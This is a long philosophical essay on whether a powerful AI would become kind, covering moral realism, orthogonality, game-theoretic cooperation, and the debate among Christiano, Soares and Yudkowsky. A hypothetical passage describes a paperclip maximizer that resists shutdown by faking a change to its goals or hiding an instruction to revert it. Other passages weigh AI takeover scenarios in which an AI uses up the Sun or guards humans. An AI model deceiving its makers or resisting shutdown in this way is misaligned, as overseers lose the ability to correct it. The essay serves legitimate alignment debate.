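People who reason about ethics usually start from intuitions, such as that pain is bad or that parents should look after their children. Street (2006) argued that the evolutionary origin of these intuitions creates a dilemma for moral realists. Ancestors who felt strongly that they should protect their children had more surviving descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. If evolution shaped our values without regard to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to match it. If realists say instead that evolution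 favoured people who could perceive moral truths, they need to explain what this adds to the simpler account that the feelings spread because of the behaviour they caused.

Street concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who do the valuing. On her view, an alien with a different evolutionary past could reason flawlessly from its own starting values and never arrive at ours.

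Realists usually answer that general reasoning can do more than it evolved to do. Understanding quantum mechanics and proving theorems about infinite sets didn't help our ancestors reproduce, yet humans can now do both. Adelstein says the same is true of morality. He adds that an AI able to take over the world would have to know a great deal of mathematics, and if it can discover facts about numbers, which aren't physical, it should be able to discover moral facts too.

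But mathematical errors show up in practice in a way that moral errors don't seem to. A machine that gets its calculus wrong will build bridges that fall down. A paperclip maximizer that is wrong about whether suffering is bad will make just as many paperclips, so its work won't reveal the error. A commenter on Adelstein's post compares the assumptions behind human morality to Euclid's parallel postulate, which seemed self-evident until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. A mind that started from different moral assumptions might likewise build a consistent morality that most people would find appalling.

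Street's argument may count less against kindness than against other values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in 2012 that evolution easily explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but less easily explains the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, so that belief is more likely to come from reason. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree that goodwill towards strangers is so hard to explain, since they see it as family feeling that spread beyond its original purpose. If their account is right, evolution explains at least the feeling behind impartial concern, and the belief loses some of its protection from Street's argument.

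Language models already give sensible answers to many moral questions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking one whether it would consider infecting everyone alive with tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused and gave good moral reasons. This is evidence against the old view that a machine would be too literal-minded to understand what people object to. But the model learned from human writing, so its answer doesn't show that intelligence discovers moral truth unaided.

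### Knowing what is right and not caring

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Someone who believes there is water in the next room will go and get it only if he wants a drink. By the same argument, a machine that believed it ought to help an injured hedgehog would help only if it wanted to do what it ought to do, or wanted something else that helping would achieve.

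Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs are an exception. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. Externalists think she could make the judgement and feel no motivation. Their standard example is the amoralist, who knows what is right and doesn't care. She might be an ethics professor who gives excellent moral advice but feels no motivation to follow it herself.

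Neither side is close to a consensus. The rationalist argument seems to need both moral realism and internalism about moral motivation. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, while 41 percent favoured internalism and 45 percent externalism. If the same people answered both questions, between 7 and 41 percent of them could hold both realism and internalism.

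Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), cites these figures and argues that the combination wouldn't guarantee good behaviour anyway. He begins with the claim that moral reasoning is closely connected to general intelligence. Besides Müller and Cannon, he discusses Peter Railton, who suggested that a mind learns to respond to a situation's moral features together with its other features. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If Railton is right, removing a machine's moral sensitivity might seriously impair its problem-solving.

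Dung replies that an agent can understand morality without being motivated by it. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human and still want only paperclips. It could reconsider that goal, but changing it would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it would have no motive to change. In a summary of the paper, he gives the example of a football player who wants his team to win. If the player's goal changed, he might join the other side, so the change would be bad by the standard of his present goal.

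Dung acknowledges that people change their goals after reflection, but he suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like the human drives for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. But people on hunger strike still feel hungry and refuse food because they care about something else more. The comparison therefore works only for a machine that has nothing else to care about. Dung also suggests that humans and AI systems may differ, so that intelligence and goals are independent in machines but not in humans.

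Dung then grants his opponents the strongest form of internalism, on which a sincere moral judgement always motivates. He points out that even this doesn't show that a superintelligence that knew the moral truth would be motivated to act on it, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what knowledge will cause an agent to do. Internalists don't deny that the cheating professor could exist. They say she isn't really judging that cheating is wrong, perhaps because she is using the word without fully meaning it. Similarly, a machine could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalists would add only that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting".

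We think this defeats the argument from strong internalism. It is less effective against Kant and Parfit, who think that an agent unmoved by a good reason is to that extent irrational. Dung mentions a conditional form of internalism that suits them better. It holds that moral judgements motivate anyone who is practically rational. He replies that a superintelligence might not be rational in this sense. Rationalists can agree, but they must then show that lacking this rationality would make a machine worse at planning, or that whatever makes machines good at planning tends to make them rational in this sense too.

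Railton's suggestion comes closest to such a link, because it concerns how minds acquire their abilities. But he would need evidence that a mind can't learn to predict and plan well without also coming to care about others, and psychopaths who plan competently make that doubtful.

Dung also offers some evidence that goals and ability are independent. In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward and a system learns to collect as much of it as possible. Developers can train systems to excel at pursuing almost any reward, and some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing as intended. But a system that plays video games has no knowledge of ethics, so its behaviour can't show what a machine would do if it understood why its goal was worthless. Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce the ability to solve a wide range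 of complex real-world tasks, and whether his argument applies to systems trained in other ways.

### No argument compels every possible mind

Yudkowsky made a more general objection in his 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. A mind is a physical system, and hearing an argument changes its state. For any system that becomes convinced, one could in principle build another that responds differently. So no argument, however good, can persuade every possible mind. Lewis Carroll wrote in 1895 about a tortoise that accepts each premise of a simple proof and still refuses to draw the conclusion.

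Yudkowsky's objection applies to arithmetic as much as to ethics, so it can't show that there are no moral truths. It also doesn't settle how common such minds would be, and neither does the orthogonality thesis. Adelstein observes that we can imagine a brilliant reasoner whose only mistake is rejecting evolution, but we would still expect a superintelligence to accept it.

Planning requires drawing conclusions, so training would eliminate minds like Carroll's tortoise, which refuses to draw them. But a mind can understand every fact about a hedgehog's pain, not care, and still plan just as well. Unless rationalists can name some useful ability that this mind would lack, Yudkowsky's objection leaves them with little reason to expect such minds to be rare.

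### Moral truth without kindness

Even a machine that discovered the moral truth and acted on it might not be kind. If that truth were strict utilitarianism, the machine would have the reason Carlsmith describes for replacing people. Häggström quotes a compromise Bostrom proposed, in which humans would keep the Milky Way and the machine would convert roughly a hundred billion other galaxies into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Most people might accept that, but a machine that counted only pleasure would have no reason to leave the Milky Way to humans.

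Müller and Cannon write that some arguments support regarding human extinction as the ethically best outcome, though neither of them advocates it. Adelstein accepts that if it were objectively good to kill us, we shouldn't try to prevent it. His position is consistent, but it gives no assurance that a machine's moral insight would protect people.

A rational agent might also stop at self-interest. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, could not see how to prove that the distinction between oneself and others doesn't matter when deciding what to pursue. Adelstein concedes that reason doesn't obviously require anyone to care about others.

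Kantian ethics is closer to kindness than a theory that counts only pleasure, because it gives weight to what each existing agent has chosen. But Kant thought that people owe duties directly only to rational beings, which excludes animals such as hedgehogs. Korsgaard has since argued that Kantians should include animals. So moral realism by itself doesn't settle whether morality requires kindness at all.

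### Convergence without moral truth

Minds might come to share goals even if moral realism is false, just as people in most countries drive on the right without believing that side is morally correct. Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's final goal as a point that moves as the AI revises it. The point could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order is right. There could also be several places where it can settle, in which case developers would have to start the AI near a good one.

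Petersen describes how coherence could make goals converge. A goal like making paperclips is vague, he argues, because it leaves unclear whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that can never hold paper because all the paper has become clips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out its own final goal. This seems impossible, because the machine would need a standard for choosing, and that standard would then be its real goal. Petersen replies that the standard could be overall coherence among the machine's beliefs, plans and goals, which is too formal to be a goal itself.

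To be coherent over time, the machine would have to cooperate with its future selves. But software can be copied and split, so Petersen thinks it would find no sharp line between its future selves and other agents that continue its projects. It would also see its human designers as earlier agents in the same project, and would realise that they wanted paperclips people could use. The designers' goals are connected with other people's goals. Petersen suggests that a machine trying to reconcile all these goals would be reasoning ethically, or nearly so. He gives this about a 30 percent chance of happening automatically, and accepts that the argument would fail for a machine with a goal simple enough to program exactly.

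The step back to the designers' reasons is the least convincing. Humans know that natural selection shaped them to reproduce, and many use contraception anyway. A machine could likewise understand why its designers wanted paperclips without adopting their reasons. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* more cautiously claims that any agent pursuing a goal needs some way of ranking values. It allows that this ranking might govern only the steps towards the goal, while the goal remains arbitrary.

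In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider other ways intelligence might lead to good behaviour. A machine might treat people well because doing so benefits it, keep a benevolent disposition it already had, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They think each is either insufficient or unlikely unless developers design for it.

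## The case that living among other agents makes minds kind

Rationalists want their argument to apply even to a mind that has never met another. A different argument starts from the fact that most intelligent creatures we know of live among others who want different things and can retaliate or refuse to help. If living this way rewards agents who care about their partners, many kinds of mind could become kind without discovering any moral truths. For this argument to succeed, repeated dealings must make cooperation advantageous, which is fairly easy to show. Agents must also commonly become good cooperators by coming to care about their partners, which is much harder to show.

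### Why repeated dealings reward cooperation

Suppose two traders exchange sealed crates, and each can either fill the crate or cheat by sending it empty. If both are honest, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the honest trader gets 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and label the payoffs T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). Cheating always earns a trader more points, 5 instead of 3 if the other is honest and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Two selfish traders who meet only once will therefore get 1 point each, though both would have preferred the 3 they would have got by being honest.

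Now suppose that after every exchange there is a chance δ of another one. Each trader is honest until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. A trader who stays honest can expect a total of

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A trader who cheats immediately gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP / (1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If the chance of another round is 0.9, the honest trader expects 30 points and the cheat expects 14. The threshold rises if cheating earns more points, or if the cheat loses less afterwards.

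This works only if the traders don't know which exchange will be their last. If both know, neither can threaten to retaliate for cheating in that exchange, so both will cheat. Since both will cheat in the last exchange, neither has a reason to be honest in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

The calculation also shows only that cooperation can last once it exists. Two traders who always cheat each other are stuck too, because neither gains by becoming honest alone. Even very intelligent agents may not escape this sort of waste. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that, in hindsight, some settlement would always have been better for both sides than a fight, but the strategy that looks best to an agent who is unsure about its opponent may still risk one. A trader who doesn't know how badly the other needs the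 deal might reasonably make a tough demand, and lose the deal.

### Tit for tat and extortion

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play this game against one another, with the same payoffs. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest of the 14 entries, and it won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again.

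The eight best programs in the first tournament were all "nice", which Axelrod defined as never being the first to cheat. Tit for tat isn't nice in any other sense, since it is a one-sentence rule with no concern for anybody. It can never outscore its partner in a match, but it won the tournament because it did fairly well with almost every program.

Axelrod also simulated what would happen over many generations if successful programs left more copies. One program that was good at exploiting weak opponents multiplied at first, then declined as those opponents died out.

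In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved a less comforting result. A player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed relationship between the two players' scores. Such a player can extort its partner, for instance by ensuring that its own gain above the 1 point for mutual cheating is always three times its partner's. It does this by cheating with carefully chosen probabilities that depend on what happened in the previous round. The partner does best by cooperating every time, which earns it about 1.9 points a round while the extortioner earns about 3.7. If the partner always cheats instead, both end up with 1.

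Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin then studied what happens to such strategies in evolving populations. Two extortioners who meet each earn only 1 point a round, so extortion does badly once it becomes common. In all but the smallest populations, evolution favoured generous strategies, which cooperate with cooperators, forgive some cheating and accept more than half of the resulting loss. So generosity does well when many roughly equal agents meet repeatedly. A powerful agent with one weak partner and nobody else to deal with is in a much better position to extort.

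### From cooperation to feeling

These programs have no feelings, but Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that the same pressures could produce feelings in animals, above all in humans. He imagined a drowning man who has a 1 in 2 chance of dying if nobody helps. A rescuer has a 1 in 20 chance of drowning, in which case both die. If their positions are later reversed and the other man takes the same risk, each has swapped a 1 in 2 chance of death for about a 1 in 10 chance. Both gain, even though they are unrelated and Hamilton's rule therefore doesn't predict that either would help.

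Trivers argued that our emotions regulate these exchanges. Sympathy leads us to help people who need it badly and will therefore be especially grateful. Anger discourages cheats, and guilt leads a cheat to make amends before he loses a friend.

An agent that calculated well enough could manage the same exchanges without the emotions, but in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank explained why a person with real feelings might do better. Someone who is honest only when it benefits him will cheat whenever he is sure nobody can catch him, and people who know this won't leave him alone with the till. Someone who would feel terrible about stealing is worth hiring, if employers can recognise her. Frank thought they often can, because blushing and some of the facial muscles that express emotion are hard to control. In an experiment he ran with two psychologists, people who had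 talked to strangers for half an hour predicted better than chance which of those strangers would cheat in a one-off game.

On this account, the honest employee gives up some chances to steal but gets jobs that a calculating person can't. The feeling has to be real because the signal comes from it, and a faker would have to produce the signal without the feeling.

Frank's argument so far concerns partners who can choose whom to trust, which a hedgehog can't do. But it can be extended to a driver who rescues a hedgehog, because she shows anyone watching that her helpfulness doesn't depend on repayment. Her kindness to a weak creature may therefore earn her the trust of stronger ones. We think this is the most promising explanation of how social life could produce kindness rather than just cooperation. It works only if the observers' trust is worth having and the driver's kindness is a trait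 she can't easily suppress when they leave.

Cooperation can also create goodwill directly. Axelrod described quiet stretches of the Western Front in the First World War, where opposing troops tacitly agreed not to shoot to kill. When a salvo of shells broke one of these truces, a German soldier climbed onto his parapet, shouted that he was very sorry and hoped no one was hurt, and blamed the Prussian artillery. Axelrod thought that mutual restraint had led the two sides to care about each other's welfare. The story shows that cooperation can awaken sympathy in humans, but these soldiers were already capable of sympathy before the war. It doesn't show whether cooperation could create sympathy in a mind that had none.

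### Why sociopathy hasn't spread

If caring about others were a serious handicap, we might expect evolution to have removed it. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares presents its survival as evidence for the social view before arguing against that view. There don't seem to be any simple changes to human psychology that would help people reproduce much more successfully, and sociopathy, a lasting lack of concern for others, hasn't spread to everyone. People can often spot those who want to make deals without caring about their partners, and such people do less well as a result.

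Estimates of how many people lack concern for others depend on the test. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated the rate of psychopathy, a closely related diagnosis, at about 4.5 percent of adults across all the tests they covered, but about 1.2 percent on the strictest clinical checklist.

Frank's theory roughly predicts a small minority of cheats. When nearly everyone is trustworthy, people don't bother to check, so cheats prosper. As cheats become more common, people check more carefully and cheats lose their advantage. The psychologist Linda Mealey argued in 1995 that this sort of balance keeps sociopathy at a low level. If she is right, social life doesn't make every mind kind, even in our own species, because it always leaves room for some who aren't.

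The low figure may also have little to do with kindness. Tests for psychopathy measure impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour as well as callousness, and impulsive people tend to get caught. A patient, careful agent without sympathy might do much better than the sociopaths that psychologists study, and might be much harder to detect, since humans learned to read faces and voices produced by brains like their own. We can conclude that caring isn't a ruinous disadvantage among humans, but this may not hold among agents that lack our ways of detecting liars.

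### Does the pattern hold on a larger scale?

Some writers think social life makes minds kind far beyond our species. *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), by the futurist John Smart, draws on his work with the philosopher Clément Vidal. They compare the universe to a living thing, in which some processes are unpredictable and others, like an embryo's growth, reliably reach the same result. Smart believes that ethics and empathy develop reliably. He argues that well-built networks survive better than individuals or groups do, and that they are held together by ethics and empathy, which grow as the network becomes more complex. He therefore expects advanced civilisations to be morally better than ours on average. The Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev believed something similar, and from 1999 he used a radio telescope to send greetings to nearby stars without asking anyone's permission.

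Smart concedes that there is little science today to prove or disprove these beliefs. He relies largely on historians and psychologists who think human violence has declined, and we can't infer from one species on one planet whether the decline was bound to happen. A network can also be complex and stable while some members treat others terribly, as slave-owning empires were for centuries, because it needs cooperation only among the members strong enough to break it.

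A related worry is about how agents treat outsiders. *Altruism* (Caleiro, 2021), an anthropology thesis that is optimistic about altruism's future, says that many accounts of its evolution trace altruism within groups to conflict between groups. If those accounts are right, the pressures that make group members good to one another may also make them hostile to everyone else.

Ben Goertzel, who has worked for decades on building human-level AI and once headed research at Yudkowsky's institute, replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025 with *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He accepts the orthogonality thesis in theory but argues that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and humans are compassionate towards a wider range of creatures than most mammals are. He thinks greater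 intelligence lets us empathise with beings unlike ourselves.

But mammals, unlike most reptiles, also nurse their young, so we can't tell from the comparison whether intelligence, parenting or group life is responsible. If it is parenting, the pattern is no reason to expect kindness from a clever machine that never had young.

Goertzel has a better point about where AI will come from. Yudkowsky and Soares's side sometimes argues that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Goertzel agrees but replies that nobody will pick one at random. People will build "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the job of serving at least some humans. He wants thousands or millions of people to help govern them. This gives developers some hope of a kind AI, but its kindness would come as much from inheriting human values as from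 a tendency of minds to converge on kindness.

### Winning trust without caring

Soares mentions three ways to win trust without caring: having a reputation for honesty, having a mind that others can read, and merging completely with potential allies.

Reputation can keep agents cooperating if they expect to go on dealing with people who hear about their past. Banks lend to customers with good credit records whether or not those customers care about the bank. Frank would reply that a record shows only how someone behaved when others could check, so it can't reassure a partner about the one occasion when cheating is safe. A partner who could read the person's mind would not have to rely on the record. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz showed how two programs that can read each other's code could cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each contains the instruction "if the other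 program is identical to me, cooperate; otherwise cheat". Neither can exploit the other, since any change to its own code would make the other cheat. Humans can't read each other's minds this way, so they have had to rely on outward signs such as blushing.

Merging removes the problem of trust between agents, because afterwards there is no partner left to betray. An AI that wants paperclips and another that wants stamps could jointly build a successor that makes some of each, then shut themselves down. The successor would want what each of them wanted, and would want it for its own sake, which looks a little like kindness. But the merger would include only the wishes of agents with something to offer, so a hedgehog would get nothing from it.

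Social pressure could make a single ruthless agent partly kind. Suppose a paperclip maximizer expects its makers to switch it off. It could rewrite its own goals so that it cares about their wishes as much as it cares about paperclips, because it would make more paperclips with divided goals than if it were switched off. It might then include the rest of humanity, to reassure everyone else who could stop it. Social pressure would then have produced a terminal goal. But the plan works only if the makers can tell that the change is genuine, and the AI would prefer to persuade them without changing, or to hide an instruction that changes it back later. If they can't read its mind well enough to find such an instruction, a fake change would earn as much trust as a real one and produce more paperclips.

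Early humans couldn't read or merge minds, so they had fewer ways to win trust without caring about each other. Other creatures in their position might also become kind. Software can be copied, inspected and combined, at least in principle, so it has less need to care about others to win their trust.

### When one side is much stronger

All these arguments assume that the parties need each other. Suppose that one trader becomes so powerful that it can get 2.9 points a round without any cooperation, almost as much as the 3 it gets from honest trade. The threshold for that trader becomes

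(5 − 3) / (5 − 2.9) ≈ 0.95.

The relationship now has to last about 21 rounds on average, up from two, before the threat of losing it will deter the stronger trader from cheating. If that trader can get 3 points alone, the threshold is 1. It then gains 2 points immediately by cheating and loses nothing later, so no chance of future trade short of certainty can deter it.

Strength can also increase the temptation. If P stays at 1 but the stronger trader could seize goods worth 50 points, the threshold is 47/49, or about 0.96. Even if the weaker trader would be a useful partner for years, the stronger one could still gain more by robbing it.

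People often illustrate the danger of powerful AI by saying that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) argues in *We don’t trade with ants* that this is because we can't communicate with ants, not because they have nothing to offer. They could clean out pipes, scare off other insects or just leave our kitchens. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, so a colony might accept $5 worth of sugar to clean the floor of a small cafeteria, where a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. An AI could talk to us, so communication would not prevent it from trading with us. Grace allows that AI systems may eventually be able to do everything humans can, but not necessarily as soon as they become powerful.

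Her readers replied that, besides communication, trade requires that the ants keep their side of the bargain and that we can't build something that does the work more cheaply. If we could make tiny robots that needed less than $5 a day, they would soon replace talking ants. Other readers pointed out that humans can communicate to some extent with some animals, but mostly own them instead of trading with them. A beekeeper takes the honey, leaves cheap syrup in its place and replaces a queen that causes trouble. We keep the bees alive because they have something we want, but they don't have much say in how they live.

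Even someone who is worse at everything can be worth trading with, but *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that this economic result assumes either side could refuse to trade and live on its own. In David Ricardo's example, England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs only 90 and 80. If England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they swap one for one, England saves 20 hours and Portugal saves 10. Either country could refuse this swap, but horses never chose to work for their owners and couldn't leave when cars replaced them. A dictator who ruled both countries might still divide the work efficiently, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what he wanted.

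The weaker party also uses resources that the stronger one could use. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, a share that a superintelligence might otherwise collect. He compares asking a superintelligence to spare that light to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault wouldn't hand over just because it was a small part of his fortune. Humans could offer to work in return for the sunlight, but Yudkowsky doubts they could make anything with it that a superintelligence couldn't make better. Soares notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI that used up the Sun would kill us even if it didn't need the atoms in our bodies.

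A powerful agent could still be kind. If it already cared about the weak, growing strong would give it no reason to stop. But the pressure that is supposed to make agents care depends on partners who can walk away or retaliate, so an agent that becomes powerful before it learns to care will feel very little of it from us. The social view offers more hope if an AI first spends a long time among equals and comes to care about them in a way that also covers the weak.

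### Kindness in case of a stronger agent

Even the most powerful agent on Earth can't be sure that it is the most powerful anywhere. It might one day meet an older alien civilisation, or discover that it is living in a simulation used to test it. Some people therefore think it should treat the weak as it would want a stronger agent to treat it. It would give up almost nothing by sparing humanity, so even a small chance of reward might make that worthwhile.

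Some people support this argument with newer decision theories, which can give an agent reason to cooperate even in a single game because its partner can predict its choice. Soares rejects the inference because such an agent cooperates only when the other side's behaviour depends on its own. It would cheat a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, since the rock will do the same thing either way. He thinks humans who release an AI without understanding its mind are like the rock. They can't tell whether the AI would cooperate in return, so their decision to release it doesn't depend on what it will do later.

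Soares asks why stronger agents elsewhere, even if they understood the AI perfectly well, would reward kindness to humans in particular. The makers of a simulation could just as easily reward an AI for pursuing its own goals efficiently, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Aliens who wanted flourishing civilisations would usually get more of them by building their own than by trading with a paperclip maximizer to preserve ours.

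This reply is strongest if we know nothing about what powerful strangers want, because the possible rewards for kindness and for everything else then roughly cancel out. If kindness is common among intelligent species, they don't cancel, and a cautious AI has some reason to leave us alone. Soares allows that friendly aliens might buy stored copies of human minds from the AI that had killed us. So the argument for sparing us works best if many minds are already kind, and it can't explain how they became kind. An AI that spared us only as insurance would also be cooperating with the strangers it feared, and would lose its reason to spare us once it was confident they weren't coming.

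## The case that a small amount of kindness is likely

An AI that cared about people even slightly, for their own sake, would have a reason to spare them that didn't depend on who might be watching. Paul Christiano thinks there is a fair chance that a powerful AI would care that much. In his 2023 comments under Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he argued only about tiny amounts of kindness, enough for an agent to go to a little trouble for a weak species but not to make a big sacrifice.

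### How much is a little?

Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would use to help weak agents get what they want. If we picture a mind with conflicting drives as a committee bargaining over a budget, the mind's kindness is roughly the fraction of members who are kind. He puts humanity's kindness well above a millionth. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he equates a trillionth of humanity's resources with about $100 a year. A millionth is then about $100 million a year, and the RSPCA, a British animal charity, alone spends more than that.

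People also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, which this measure doesn't count. Christiano answers that we kill cows because it helps us get something else we want, and that we wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. So a slightly kind agent is safe to live beside only if it would gain almost nothing by killing its neighbours.

Christiano thinks an AI would be in that position, because killing humanity would add at most a billionth to its resources. To keep the Earth habitable, the AI would have to build its industry a little more slowly, which he guesses would delay it by about a month. Because the universe is expanding, the delay would put some distant galaxies out of reach, but these are a minute fraction of what the AI could still collect. Carl Shulman, who agrees with nearly all of Christiano's comment, adds that stopping humans from building a rival AI would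 also take few resources. He says even several AI guards for each person would use little compared with what it takes to keep that person alive.

Yudkowsky's figures on sunlight give a sense of what these shares could provide. The Earth intercepts about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output. If an AI controlled only the Sun and gave us a billionth of its light, the Earth would get about twice the sunlight it gets now. A trillionth would leave the planet dark, but it is still about 380 trillion watts, roughly 20 times as much power as civilisation uses today. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, or 800 billion watts for everyone alive. Even a trillionth could therefore keep everyone alive in some artificial habitat.

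Christiano thinks a powerful AI might care enough to spare us. Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault, who wouldn't give a stranger $77 just because he is rich, doesn't rebut this view. It is a good objection to a different claim, that the solar system is so large that even an uncaring AI would leave the Earth alone.

### Why a mind might care a little

Human preferences are messy. Christiano points out that people would give up more than a trillionth of their resources to treat fictional characters well, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects most minds to be similarly messy, and a mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances to include a kind one.

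Suppose each of a mind's preferences has a one in a million chance of being kind. A mind with a single preference will almost certainly be unkind. If it has a million independent preferences, the chance that at least one is kind is about 63 percent, and with three million it is about 95 percent. If the preferences all come from the same source, extra ones raise the chance much less.

The result also depends on the one-in-a-million figure. Yudkowsky notes that if Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money after about 2 billion purchases, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on. If a random preference had a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being kind, a mind with a trillion preferences would have only a one in a hundred million chance of having a kind one.

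Christiano thinks an AI is much more likely to want to be kind to humans than to have some random preference, because humans made it and it has dealt with them throughout its existence. He says there are many plausible ways for a mind to care a little about the civilisation that created it. But he says it might care "one way or the other", so it might want people dead.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long taken part in these debates, argued that a mind messy enough to devote a trillionth of its resources to protecting the weak might devote another trillionth to watching its enemies suffer. He thought he might prefer death to whatever such a mind did with people. Christiano had set spite aside from the start because he was answering only the claim that an AI would be indifferent enough to use people for their atoms. His argument is evidence against indifference, but it doesn't show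 that an AI that isn't indifferent would be good for us.

His other reason is that natural selection would have almost no effect on so little kindness. As a rule of thumb, biologists say a harmful trait is too mild for selection to remove if it reduces reproduction by a fraction well below 1/(2N), where N is the effective size of the breeding population. For our ancestors, N was perhaps 10,000, which gives a threshold of one in 20,000. If giving away a millionth of one's resources reduces reproduction by a millionth, that reduction is 50 times smaller than the threshold, and giving away a trillionth would have even less effect.

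But selection that is too weak to remove slight kindness is also too weak to create it, so slight kindness would have to arise as a side effect of something else, such as a stronger tendency to help useful neighbours. Christiano accepts this and concludes that the question is mostly about the quirks of particular minds and what they find easy to learn. He says he has no idea which conditions make evolved life kind, but he objects that Soares and Yudkowsky have no good grounds for being so much surer than he is.

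### What one kind species tells us

Humans are the only species we know of that could build an AI, and they are at least slightly kind. Christiano therefore finds it striking that anyone would be confident AI will be a million times less kind.

One example of a kind species can persuade someone moderately sceptical that kindness is common, but not someone who was nearly certain it is rare. Suppose either 90 percent of intelligent species are slightly kind or only 1 in 1,000 are. Finding that a species is slightly kind is 900 times more likely if kindness is common, so it multiplies the odds in favour of "common" by 900. Someone who had given "common" a 1 percent chance should now give it about 90 percent, while someone who had given it 1 in 10,000 should only go up to about 8 percent.

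This argument works only if the example wasn't picked because it was kind. Critics suspect that it was, and compare Christiano to the Texan in an old joke who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Any species might be impressed by its own peculiar traits and expect to find them everywhere.

Christiano agrees that this would be a mistake if people had noticed their love of art and then asked whether AI would love art too, since a species without art would never have thought to ask. But any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to wonder whether the AI will kill it. Humans would have had reason to ask that even if they were heartless, so they are a fair test of the question.

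That answers the charge as far as survival is concerned, but Soares thinks it still applies to the kind of caring the AI would need. He can imagine many minds wanting to grant a weaker creature's wishes within some limit on resources. He is far more sceptical that they would want to treat it well in a way humans would find reasonable, because that standard comes from us.

Another difficulty is that AIs are trained rather than evolved, so even if humans show that evolution often produces kindness, training might not. Christiano responds that AI developers are at least trying to make their systems kind, whereas nobody was trying to make humans kind as they evolved. He doesn't think evolution is obviously more likely than training to produce kindness. He says that arguments about the difference could reasonably lower the chance of a slightly kind AI to about 50 percent or somewhat less, but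 not to nearly zero.

### Do the causes multiply or add up?

Yudkowsky expects AI to lack kindness because he thinks many accidents contributed to human kindness. Christiano counted about ten in Yudkowsky's account, including the need to trade favours and the habit of using one's own brain to model other people's. He drew the opposite conclusion, because if ten different things made humans kinder, an alien species will probably have its own set of things that make it kinder.

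Both conclusions can follow from the same list. Suppose there are ten independent factors, and a new species has a 50 percent chance of having each one.

- If kindness needs all ten, its probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent.
- If any three are enough, its probability is about 95 percent. Of the 1,024 equally likely combinations, only 56 contain fewer than three factors.

If every factor on the list is necessary, the probabilities multiply and each new factor makes kindness rarer, but if the factors add up, each one is another way for kindness to arise. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on something close to the first case. Christiano says the factors look like separate contributions mixed together, and that nobody has argued that humans got an unusually favourable set.

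Adding doesn't guarantee a high probability. If each of ten factors has a 10 percent chance of being present, a species will have three or more only about 7 percent of the time. That is still far higher than the one in 10 billion chance of having all ten.

Christiano also says that a longer list of additive factors reduces the variance of kindness across species. The variance of a sum actually grows as we add independent factors, but the spread shrinks relative to the average. If each factor has a 50 percent chance of being present, one factor gives an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.5. Ten factors give an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 1.6, and forty give 20 and about 3.2. So the more small causes kindness has, the less likely humans are to be far kinder than a typical species.

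The factors also have to be independent, and several on Yudkowsky's list seem to come from one source, life in small bands of hunter-gatherers. A mind whose ancestors never lived that way could lack them all. This matters more for AI than for aliens, because we know that an AI had no such ancestors. Christiano therefore suggests a separate list for AI: being kind to humans is a very good strategy during training, the people around an AI expect it to at least appear kind, and developers train it to imitate humans.

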